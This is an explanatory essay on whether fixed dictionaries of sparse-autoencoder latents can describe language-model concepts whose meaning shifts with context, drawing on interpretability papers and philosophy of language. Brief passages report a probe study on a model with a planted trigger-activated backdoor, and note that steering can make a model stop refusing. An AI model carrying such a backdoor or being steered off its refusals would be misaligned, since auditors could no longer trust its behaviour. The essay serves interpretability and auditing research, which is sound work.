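# Can a fixed dictionary of concepts describe a model whose meanings shift with context?

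## What a concept dictionary is and how context can upset it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One of their main tools is a concept dictionary, a fixed list of patterns in the numbers, each with a short description such as "deception" or "medical text". A dictionary that researchers label and keep for reuse is called a concept inventory.

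Whether a fixed list can do this job depends on how the patterns behave when the surrounding text changes. An auditor checking a model for hidden or harmful tendencies might find that a "deception" pattern never appears in a test. That result offers little reassurance if the pattern indicates something else in the conversations that matter, or if removing it there changes the output differently.

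### Activations, directions and superposition

A model passes text through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers it computes for one piece of text at one layer. An activation with two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody can draw the space they occupy, but the geometry works the same way. A direction is a fixed vector in that space that researchers take to represent something.

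A single number in an activation, called a neuron, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore looked for meaning in directions that span many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature. A feature here is a property the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Many concepts correspond to directions, but some form curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

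A space with *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

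Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, and the number of *almost* perpendicular directions, which overlap only slightly, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But when too many features are active together, there can be several ways to decompose an activation into features. Superposition is well established in toy networks but remains a hypothesis in large language models because, as Barez and colleagues point out, neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

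### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, the task is to recover those directions from the activations. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s. For language models, researchers now use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the model's activations.

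An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each entry is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features" as well, which blurs the line between what a tool has produced and what the model represents.) The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are the latent's rule for when it is active. Negative results become zero, so most latents are inactive on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions dᵢ:

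x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers, over a large collection of activations, to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance between *x* and its rebuilt copy x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a λ that researchers choose. The penalty uses this sum instead of the more natural count of active latents because a count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it can't guide the small adjustments made in training. Researchers also usually fix each direction's length at one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its strengths, without reducing the number of active latents.

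The first dictionaries of this kind for language models date from 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with two small models whose activations had 512 and 1,024 numbers. Bricken and colleagues followed a month later with a one-layer model and dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, so they missed up to 35 per cent. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

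Those models are now old, but the design is still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAE latents as development tools for language models.

### The word "virus" in two dimensions

An invented example makes the loss concrete. Suppose activations have just two numbers and the dictionary has three latents:

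- d₁ = (1, 0), with the label "computing"
- d₂ = (0, 1), with the label "disease"
- d₃ = (0.7, 0.7), with the label "harmful thing that spreads"

Three directions in two dimensions must overlap, so this is superposition in miniature. Suppose also that the word "virus" produces the activation (0.7, 1.7) in a medical text and (1.7, 0.7) in a text about software. Each activation has more than one exact decomposition:

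| Text | Activation | With d₃ | Summed strengths | Without d₃ | Summed strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (0.7, 1.7) | d₃ + d₂ | 2.0 | 0.7·d₁ + 1.7·d₂ | 2.4 |
| Software | (1.7, 0.7) | d₃ + d₁ | 2.0 | 1.7·d₁ + 0.7·d₂ | 2.4 |

Mixtures of the two accounts are also possible. If d₃ has strength *c* in the medical text, d₁ must have 0.7 − 0.7*c* and d₂ must have 1.7 − 0.7*c*, so the strengths sum to 2.4 − 0.4*c*. Since no strength can be negative, *c* can be at most 1, where the sum reaches its minimum of 2.0. Every mixture rebuilds the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero whether "virus" is described as a spreading harm plus disease or as a good deal of disease plus some computing. A penalty on the sum of the strengths favors the first description because its sum is lower. A penalty on the *number* of active latents would leave the two accounts in the table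 tied at two each.

So the penalty helps determine what counts as a concept, and real SAEs differ in what they penalise. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative, TopK, which drops the summed penalty and keeps only the K strongest latents for each activation. The choice of K can matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them with K at 20 and 23.4 per cent with K at 50. This check is only possible on artificial data, because nobody has a true list of a language model's features.

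The encoder also adds assumptions about concepts. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some SAE designs are based on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate one concept from the rest, others on the assumption that concepts differ by angle, and each may miss concepts that don't fit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that all SAEs treat concepts as directions, which determines in advance what counts as recovering a concept.

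A workable encoder for the invented dictionary needs only simple arithmetic. Call the two numbers in the activation x₁ and x₂. The strength of "computing" is x₁ − x₂, the strength of "disease" is x₂ − x₁, and the strength of "harmful thing that spreads" is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/1.4. The encoder sets any negative result to zero. These rules give 0, 1 and 1 for the medical "virus", which is d₃ + d₂, and 1, 0 and 1 for the software "virus".

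### Where the labels come from

An SAE produces directions and strengths but doesn't name the concepts they represent. A researcher can label a latent by finding what the texts on which it is strongest have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. For one latent, these were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Since nobody can read the texts for millions of latents, a language model usually writes the labels. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the model is given texts on which the latent has high strength and texts on which it has low strength, and names the concept that distinguishes the first group.

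Cunningham and colleagues tested labels written this way by having a language model use each one to predict the latent's strength on further texts. A label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Scores in 2023 were uneven, judging by the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label. The best of the five labels, at 0.57, described a latent that was active on the number 5 and, at lower strengths, on personal names and some nouns. Shortening that label to "the number 5" would have left out the names and nouns.

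More recent scores can also be low. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested labels for 16,384 latents by how well they picked out the texts that activate each one. Only 288 labels, or 1.8 per cent, scored above 0.75, and 46 per cent scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Radiology may be unusually hard to label. Still, Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis, and they consider the evidence weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They want labels tested on how well they predict activity on unseen texts, including near misses that resemble the concept but are not instances of it.

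An inactive latent is hard to interpret too, because it does not show that the model lacks the information. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary may replace a broad latent from a smaller one. In feature absorption, a general latent may be inactive on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

### Probes and steering

Unlike a dictionary, a probe starts with a property the researcher has named. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without that property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The simplest probe consists of a single direction and a threshold. For detecting a named property, a probe often works at least as well as a dictionary. Peng and colleagues report that on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE latents did not beat classifiers that used the activations directly. They conclude that SAEs are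 useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for.

Interference also affects probes. In the invented example, a probe that measures activations along d₂ returns 1.7 for the medical "virus" and 0.7 for the software one. The 0.7 comes from d₃, since the chosen decomposition of the software text contains no disease. A threshold of 1 would fix this case but not every case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for a single linear map to read back every combination of nonzero features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of nonzero features.

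An accurate probe also doesn't settle what its direction means. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment on a model with a planted flaw that showed only when a trigger appeared in its input. The researchers built a direction from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. That direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The model's later layers may also make no use of what a probe finds.

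Steering tests for use. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is running,

x′ = x + αd

and the researcher watches what happens to the output. The direction can come from a probe, from the average difference between two sets of activations, or from an SAE latent. The strength α takes trial and error. The radiology study tried values from 1 to 100 and settled on 10, which changed the output noticeably without pushing the model too far from its normal range. Steering along a single direction can make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. But Barez and colleagues call the method brittle, since a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and an edit can succeed by a route the model does not normally use.

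### What context can change

Context can change which latents are active. In the example, "virus" activates "disease" in a medical text and "computing" in a software text, with "harmful thing that spreads" active in both. A dictionary is meant to handle this by giving an ambiguous word different descriptions, each made of entries that keep their meaning. Barez and colleagues include the same idea in their definition of a concept. Readers may need the rest of the sentence to tell whether "bank" refers to a financial institution or a riverside, but once that is clear, Barez and colleagues expect "financial institution" to be the same concept wherever it appears. Elhage and colleagues require more generally that the meaning of a feature not depend on the values of the others. They regard this as the most important property a representation can have, because it lets researchers study features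 one by one.

Two other changes would break that requirement. One is a change of reading, meaning a change in what an active latent indicates about the text or the model. Suppose a text about hospital record-keeping software is equally about computing and disease, contains nothing harmful, and has the activation d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1). The encoder gives zero for "computing" and "disease" and 0.71 for "harmful thing that spreads". The only active latent is the wrong one, and in this text it indicates a combination of two harmless topics. The latent would keep its label, because 0.71 is below the strength of 1 that it reaches on "virus", so the hospital text would not appear among its top examples. A better-fitting encoder would not obviously help, because 1.43·d₃ reconstructs (1, 1) exactly with a penalty of 1.43, which is lower than the correct answer's penalty of 2.0.

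The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because d₃ lies at 45 degrees to each of its neighbours, while directions in a real model can be nearly perpendicular. We need experiments to find out how often readings shift in practice, and whether a direction can even come to indicate the opposite of its label. But a reading can be imprecise even without interference between directions. Templeton and colleagues found latents that were active both on computer code with security holes and on abstract discussion of security holes. They warned against making too much of latents for deception, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. If a "deception" latent is active both on a crime novel and on a model's own false statement, the same label has to be read differently in each case.

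The other damaging change is in a latent's effect, which is what happens to the output when someone strengthens or removes the latent. The effect can change even when the reading doesn't. Suppose a later layer of the invented model contains a unit that computes x₁ − x₂ and sets negative results to zero. A higher result makes the word "antivirus" more likely. Steering the software text by adding d₁, "computing", moves the activation from (1.7, 0.7) to (2.7, 0.7), and the unit's output doubles from 1 to 2. Adding the same d₁ to the medical text moves the activation from (0.7, 1.7) to (1.7, 1.7), and the unit's output stays at zero. The edit has an effect only in the software text because later layers respond to the whole activation, and do so through cut-offs like this one.

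Early SAE researchers expected a latent's effects to match the conditions that activate it, and Bricken and colleagues treated this match as a mark of a good dictionary. Mismatches are more common than they expected. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of two models in Google's Gemma 2 family. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. An input score measured how many of the tokens that most activate the latent were on this list. An output score measured how much strengthening the latent made tokens on the list more likely to come next.

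Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent from an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it moderately had no recognisable effect, and steering with it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent from a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of the word "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold.

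The vocabulary projection is unreliable in early layers, but this probably didn't create the split, because many early latents gave coherent lists and the filter also helped among late latents alone. The output scores don't measure variation between contexts, since all of them come from a single neutral opening, "In my experience,".

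## The case for a core of meaning that context leaves alone

The case for a fixed dictionary can start from ordinary words. People use much the same vocabulary in courtrooms, kitchens and newspapers, and they can often understand sentences addressed to somebody else. Some philosophers explain this by saying that context greatly affects what a speaker uses words to get across but has very little effect on what the words themselves mean. A theory of model features from October 2026 gives mathematical reasons to expect a similar core of stable meaning inside language models.

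### Character and content

Some words depend on context. If Ann says "I was insulted yesterday" on Monday and Bob says the same words on Tuesday, Ann means that she was insulted on Sunday, and Bob means that he was insulted on Monday. One claim may be true and the other false, but the same dictionary entry for "I" covers both.

To explain this, Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, separated two kinds of meaning. Content is what someone says by using a sentence on a particular occasion. Character is the rule that determines the content in each context. The character of "I" is, roughly, that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Anyone who knows English knows this rule, and it is the same for Ann and Bob. Kaplan represents both kinds of meaning as functions. For a whole sentence, they are:

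character: context → content

content: circumstances → truth or falsity

The context determines that Ann's claim is about Ann and Sunday. The circumstances, meaning the state of the world, then determine whether the claim is true. A speaker may even have to change her words to keep the content the same. If Ann says "Today is beautiful" on Tuesday and wants to say the same thing on Wednesday, she has to say "Yesterday was beautiful".

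Kaplan calls such words indexicals. His list includes pronouns such as "I", "you" and "she", along with "this", "that", "here", "now", "tomorrow", "yesterday", "actual" and "present". Some, such as "that", usually need a pointing gesture to pick something out. Expressions without indexicals have a fixed character, which means they contribute the same content in every context. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same proposition no matter who says it or when.

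The distinction suggests that an entry in a concept inventory could be stable in two ways. A "disease" latent might indicate the same thing wherever it is active, as an ordinary noun does. Or, like "I", it might indicate different things in different texts according to a fixed rule. An auditor could work with either kind, but would need only a short label for the first and a statement of the rule for the second.

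### Minimalism and its tests

Philosophers disagree about how many words work like "I". Minimalists think few do. *A Tall Tale*, in which Cappelen and Lepore defend the position of their book *Insensitive Semantics*, limits the list essentially to the words Kaplan named. Leaving tense aside, they hold that every utterance of "Rudolf has had breakfast" expresses the proposition that Rudolf has had breakfast. In their view, a speaker may use the sentence to convey that Rudolf ate this morning without changing its content. Contextualists believe that context contributes far more to a sentence's content than the reference of a few special words, and many would count "this morning" as part of what the speaker said.

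Cappelen and Lepore offer tests for deciding which words are context-sensitive. One relies on reported speech. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't report this by saying "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because his "I" refers to Rich. Context-sensitive words tend to block word-for-word reports from a different context, so if a word doesn't block them, that is evidence that it isn't context-sensitive. Another test combines sentences from different contexts. "Yesterday John left" may be true on one day and "Yesterday Bill left" on another, but it doesn't follow that anyone can ever truthfully say "Yesterday John and Bill left".

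These tests are controversial because they imply that "tall" has the same content in every context. The word looks context-sensitive, since a tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player. But suppose someone talking about giraffes says "Rudolf is tall". A person who doesn't know what kind of animal Rudolf is can still report that the speaker said Rudolf is tall. Someone who hears in three separate conversations that Mount Everest, Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are tall can also say that all three are tall. Cappelen and Lepore accept that the content of "tall" stays the same, although they report that contextualists have laughed at this conclusion.

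They account for the contrary intuitions with a second thesis, speech act pluralism. It holds that a speaker says indefinitely many things with a single utterance, and that what the speaker says depends on much more than the sentence's content. "Osama bin Laden is tall" can seem true in a conversation about the heights of Saudi Arabians and false in one about professional basketball players. Cappelen and Lepore treat these judgements as evidence about what the speakers asserted, but as poor evidence about the sentence's content.

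Critics then ask what it takes to be simply tall. Cappelen and Lepore reply that a theory of language doesn't have to answer this, just as it doesn't have to explain what all funny things have in common. They add that "tall for a giraffe", the kind of fuller content that contextualists propose, is no clearer. Someone would still have to decide whether to measure a giraffe to its snout or to the hairy tip of its ear, and whether to compare it with French giraffes, living giraffes or all possible giraffes.

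The giraffe argument works against anyone who thinks a comparison class completes the content. It doesn't show that "tall" has a complete content by itself, because a contextualist can conclude that both phrases depend on the occasion. According to *Moderately Sensitive Semantics* (2007), Cappelen and Lepore misapplied their own tests and produced too short a list of context-sensitive expressions, although they were right to warn against relying on intuitions about what is said.

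### What shared content is for

If speakers nearly always convey something richer than the minimal content, minimalists need to explain what the minimal content is for. Cappelen and Lepore's answer starts from how little people know about each other. Speakers can be wrong about what their listeners believe, remember or can see, and writers may know almost nothing about their readers. Contextualists make content depend on such facts, which are unlikely to be exactly the same in any two contexts. Yet people in different contexts can all say that Napoleon was short, and someone can correctly report that they all said so.

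Minimal content would explain how this is possible, because people can grasp it without knowing much about the original setting. It may be far less than the speaker meant, but a listener who knows only that somebody called bin Laden tall still knows that the topic is bin Laden's height and has an idea of what else to find out.

This is a good argument that something carries over between contexts, but it might be less than a complete claim. A partial meaning that limited what the speaker could be saying would also exclude Sweden and pigs' ears.

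Minimalists reject that weaker option. Borg (2018), in *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, defines the view by four claims:

- Every well-formed declarative sentence has a content that can be true or false.
- That content comes entirely from the words and the grammar.
- Only a limited number of words are context-sensitive.
- People can recover the content without access to the current speaker's intentions.

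Borg describes the last claim as "word reading" rather than "mind reading". On this view, "Jill got married and had children" leaves the order of events open, even though speakers usually convey that the marriage came first.

In *Explanatory roles for minimal content* (2017), Borg also argues that some ordinary judgements about what a person said concern the speaker's liability for it, and that some of these judgements require minimal content. Borg's *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* (2024) gives an example in which Abbie asks whether Bishma wants lunch, and Bishma replies, "I've eaten." The minimal content is true if Bishma has ever eaten anything. A richer content is that he has eaten recently, and the reply also implies that he is declining lunch. What Bishma is responsible for depends on which of these counts as what he said.

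Borg discusses two British cases in which courts faced a similar question about the wording of statutes. In one, a widower claimed a tax reduction that the law gave to "a widow". The High Court refused to read the word as covering any surviving spouse. In the other, from 2002, tenancy law protected a person who had lived with a tenant "as his or her wife or husband". Same-sex couples could not yet marry, but the court read the phrase broadly enough to protect the tenant's male partner. Borg acknowledges that the rulings appear to be in tension. They show that people need to appeal to a standing meaning, but not that words have standing meanings precise enough to settle such disputes.

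Labels in a concept inventory need to work across contexts too. A person writes a label after reading a sample of texts, and an auditor later applies it to a conversation the writer never saw. A minimalist would expect the label to have a thin meaning that holds in both places. But the auditor may learn little about a particular context from a label that is true of every context, just as someone who doesn't know that Rudolf is a giraffe learns little about his height from "Rudolf is tall."

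### Features as atoms

A dictionary of directions relies on a similar idea, that each entry contributes the same thing to every activation in which it appears. Philosophers have begun to connect the two subjects. For instance, Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the design of current language models leaves room for a standing meaning of the kind minimalists want. The most developed argument for stable features, however, comes from mathematics. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate and work out what follows from it:

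f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is the text and f(x) is the activation the model computes for it. The columns of A are directions, and z(x) lists the non-negative strength of each feature on that text. This is the same weighted sum that an SAE tries to learn, except that under the postulate the sum has no reconstruction error. The model has M features, but at most K are active on any one text. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active features might include tennis, the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory.

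Because M can exceed the number of dimensions, directions can overlap, so the postulate adds a condition to ensure that each activation has only one description using K features or fewer. Any combination of up to 2K directions must have a length that is at least some fixed fraction of the length of its list of strengths. The condition covers 2K directions because two descriptions with K features each can differ in up to 2K places. If both descriptions gave the same activation, the combination given by their difference would have length zero. The condition would then force every entry in the difference to be zero, so the two descriptions would be identical.

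The invented "virus" example doesn't meet this condition, so each activation had more than one exact description. The condition is much easier to meet in the larger spaces of real models, which have room for many almost perpendicular directions.

### Why the most economical dictionary is unique

Even if each activation has only one description in a given dictionary, a different dictionary might describe the same activations equally well. Peng and colleagues prove that this can't happen among the most economical dictionaries, provided that the features are rich enough. Richness means that the model's inputs include every combination of K features, in many different proportions. If we plot the strengths of two features against each other, richness fails when all the points lie on a few straight lines through the origin, as they would if one feature were always exactly twice as strong as the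 other.

Suppose the features are rich and a rival dictionary, also well-behaved, rebuilds every activation exactly. If the rival has M entries and uses at most K at a time, it must be the original dictionary in a different order. Any rival must use at least K entries for some texts, and a rival with fewer than M entries in total must use at least 2K for some texts. Rivals that have more than M entries or use more than K at a time can still exist, so the theorem does not imply that all accurate dictionaries are the same.

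Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which shortens the description of that view. But a tree in a field must then be described as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk", which is longer than "tree". A bare sidewalk would need another word, such as "notree". The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" describe all three scenes. "Sidewalktree" would be the better word if trees and sidewalks always appeared together, but the richness condition rules that out.

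The proof compares the spaces that the two dictionaries can describe. Combining K of the original directions in different proportions fills a K-dimensional space. Each activation in that space must also be a combination of entries from the rival dictionary, which has only finitely many sets of entries. Finitely many slices of lower dimension can't fill the space, just as a few lines can't fill a plane. Given richness, one set of rival entries must therefore cover the whole space, which takes at least K directions.

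If the rival dictionary has the same size and also uses K entries at a time, its spaces match the original ones exactly. When two sets of original features share only one feature, their spaces meet along the line of that feature's direction. The matching rival spaces meet along the same line, so the rival dictionary must contain the same direction.

To rule out a rival dictionary with fewer entries, Peng and colleagues link each original direction to the rival directions needed to build it. By Hall's theorem, each original direction can be paired with a different rival direction if every set of original directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as it contains. They prove that this condition holds whenever the rival uses fewer than 2K entries at a time, so such a rival can't be smaller than the original. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified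 them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### What a smaller dictionary recovers

A real SAE doesn't meet the terms of this theorem. It may have far fewer entries than the model has features, it rebuilds activations only roughly, and it learns from one collection of texts. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this situation. Let pᵢ be the share of texts on which feature *i* is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature outside the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* entries recovers feature *i* if

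pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary made of the *m* most common features would have an error of at most roughly T(m), so a trained dictionary with an error close to the minimum can't afford to miss a feature that is much more common than that. As *m* grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the common features.

The principle requires the SAE to use the right K. For every pair of features, each must also often appear in the texts without the other, since no method can separate two features that always occur together. Even under these conditions, if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles the number of features the SAE is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

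Small dictionaries can also contain mixtures of features, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 entries was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* franchise. A dictionary of 131,072 entries had separate latents for these topics. So when a latent's interpretation changes with context, defenders of fixed dictionaries can reply that the latent may be a mixture that a larger dictionary would separate.

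Broad and narrow features need a separate theorem because a text about dogs is always also about pets. Peng and colleagues consider families with one broad feature and two narrow ones, such as pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for only one latent learns a general pet latent. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features. The theory therefore predicts that a broad latent lost through feature splitting will return in a large enough dictionary.

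### Testing three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which other programs can use to compare texts. The two models produce lists of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. The training data contained about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and passages. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 entries.

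The theory's first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a match when the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of the latents for Gemini and 69.4 per cent of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared the latents' strengths on the same texts instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

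The share was smaller at other sizes. For dictionaries of 32,768 entries it was 48.5 per cent for Gemini and 38.9 per cent for Nemotron, and SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also have many latents that don't match. But the number of recurring latents grew with dictionary size, as the recovery principle predicts. For Gemini it rose from 303 at 512 entries to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. The recurring latents also tended to be the common ones, as the theory requires. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 entries, a randomly chosen recurring latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-recurring one 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

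A match at 0.7 is a loose standard for sameness of meaning. It allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, as "harmful thing that spreads" and "disease" are in the invented dictionary. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions would almost never be that close by chance, so the matches are real, but one label might not suit both latents.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different collections of text should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the dictionaries' directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.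 At most 15 per cent of those directions matched, with a median of 1 per cent.

This comparison makes it unlikely that similarity between the collections explains all of the agreement. But every SAE had the same design and training objective, so the agreement could also come from a bias in the method. Such a bias could lead dictionaries to the same wrong answer, as the sparsity penalty did for the hospital text in the "virus" example. The two embedding models also agreed, though less often, which gives the theory some further support. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as matching if their strengths had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 11,000 latents, or 8 per cent, matched between the models' largest dictionaries. Some of the shared latents were very specific, such as one for milkvetch species.

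To test the third prediction, about broad and narrow features, Peng and colleagues used categories with known answers: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single latent that best identified its members, then tested it on held-out examples. At every level, average performance was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

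Words beginning with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the percentage of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the general "a" latent in three of the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

At 2,048 entries, narrower latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest ones. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That fits the theory, which requires the right K, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody knows the right K for a real model and a defender could blame a failed prediction on a wrong K.

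### What the theory leaves open

The uniqueness theorem assumes that atomic features exist. The experiments support this assumption but don't prove it, and they test it only loosely, because the theorems don't predict a figure such as 70 per cent. If the assumption is right, the most economical dictionary has a fixed set of directions and a fixed strength for every feature on every text. The dictionary doesn't come with labels, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the texts that activate a feature share anything a person could express in a few words.

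A feature could therefore satisfy the theorem and still need to be interpreted differently in different contexts. A "deception" feature that is active on both fiction and real lies would be an example. In Kaplan's terms, the theorem fixes something like a character, a rule that gives the feature's strength for each text. It doesn't establish that the same strength indicates the same thing in every text.

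Nor does the theorem deal with effects, since the postulate describes an activation and not what later layers do with it. For broad and narrow features, even the directions are not fully fixed. Write z for strengths and a for directions, and choose any positive number λ. The contribution of "pet" and "dog" to an activation can then take two forms:

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet)

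Both versions give the same activation, and "pet" is active on the same texts in both, as is "dog". But the direction for "dog" is different, so steering with a_dog would change the activation differently from steering with a_dog − λa_pet. A latent could therefore be active on the same texts in two dictionaries but have a different effect in each when someone strengthens it.

The tests provide little evidence about shifts of context within a conversation, but they do show that phrasing matters. Peng and colleagues could not find latents that reliably identified a city's continent until they put the city's name into the question "what continent is [city] in". So a dictionary can contain a stable feature that stays inactive until the surrounding words make it relevant.

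Each activation in the study represented a whole text, which for Nemotron was cut off after 256 tokens. In a chat model, the activation for a token late in a conversation can draw on everything before it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to.

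## The case that meaning is settled on each occasion of use

Minimalists accept that speakers can convey different things with the same sentence, but they distinguish what a speaker conveys from the sentence's content. Contextualists reject this distinction. They think the same words, used about the same object in the same condition, can express something true on one occasion and something false on another, even if the sentence contains no word like "I" or "now". The labels in a concept inventory are words, so contextualism would apply to them directly. Some philosophers also look for support for contextualism in how language models process text.

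### Painted leaves and a squash ball

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Charles Travis. Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says, "The leaves are green now." She seems to be right. Then a botanist studying leaf chemistry phones to ask for green leaves, and Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green. This time she seems to be wrong, although the leaves have not changed.

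Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, gives a simpler case. Someone who wants to know what shape a squash ball takes on the rebound watches one hit the wall and says, "The ball is round." That is false, because the ball has squashed into an oval at that moment. Someone else, who has never seen squash played and can make out only a blur, asks what shape the ball is. "The ball is round" is now a true answer. "Is round" describes the ball as round in both conversations, but the concept of being round doesn't settle whether the ball's shape is the one it has at rest or on impact.

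Travis rejects the view that such remarks are neither true nor false, because people do say true things by calling squash balls round. He also denies that their truth depends on the standards of whoever is judging them, since two judges could then disagree and both be right. He concludes that the standard comes from the circumstances in which the speaker used the words. The words' meaning limits what a speaker can say with them but doesn't fix a single condition for their truth.

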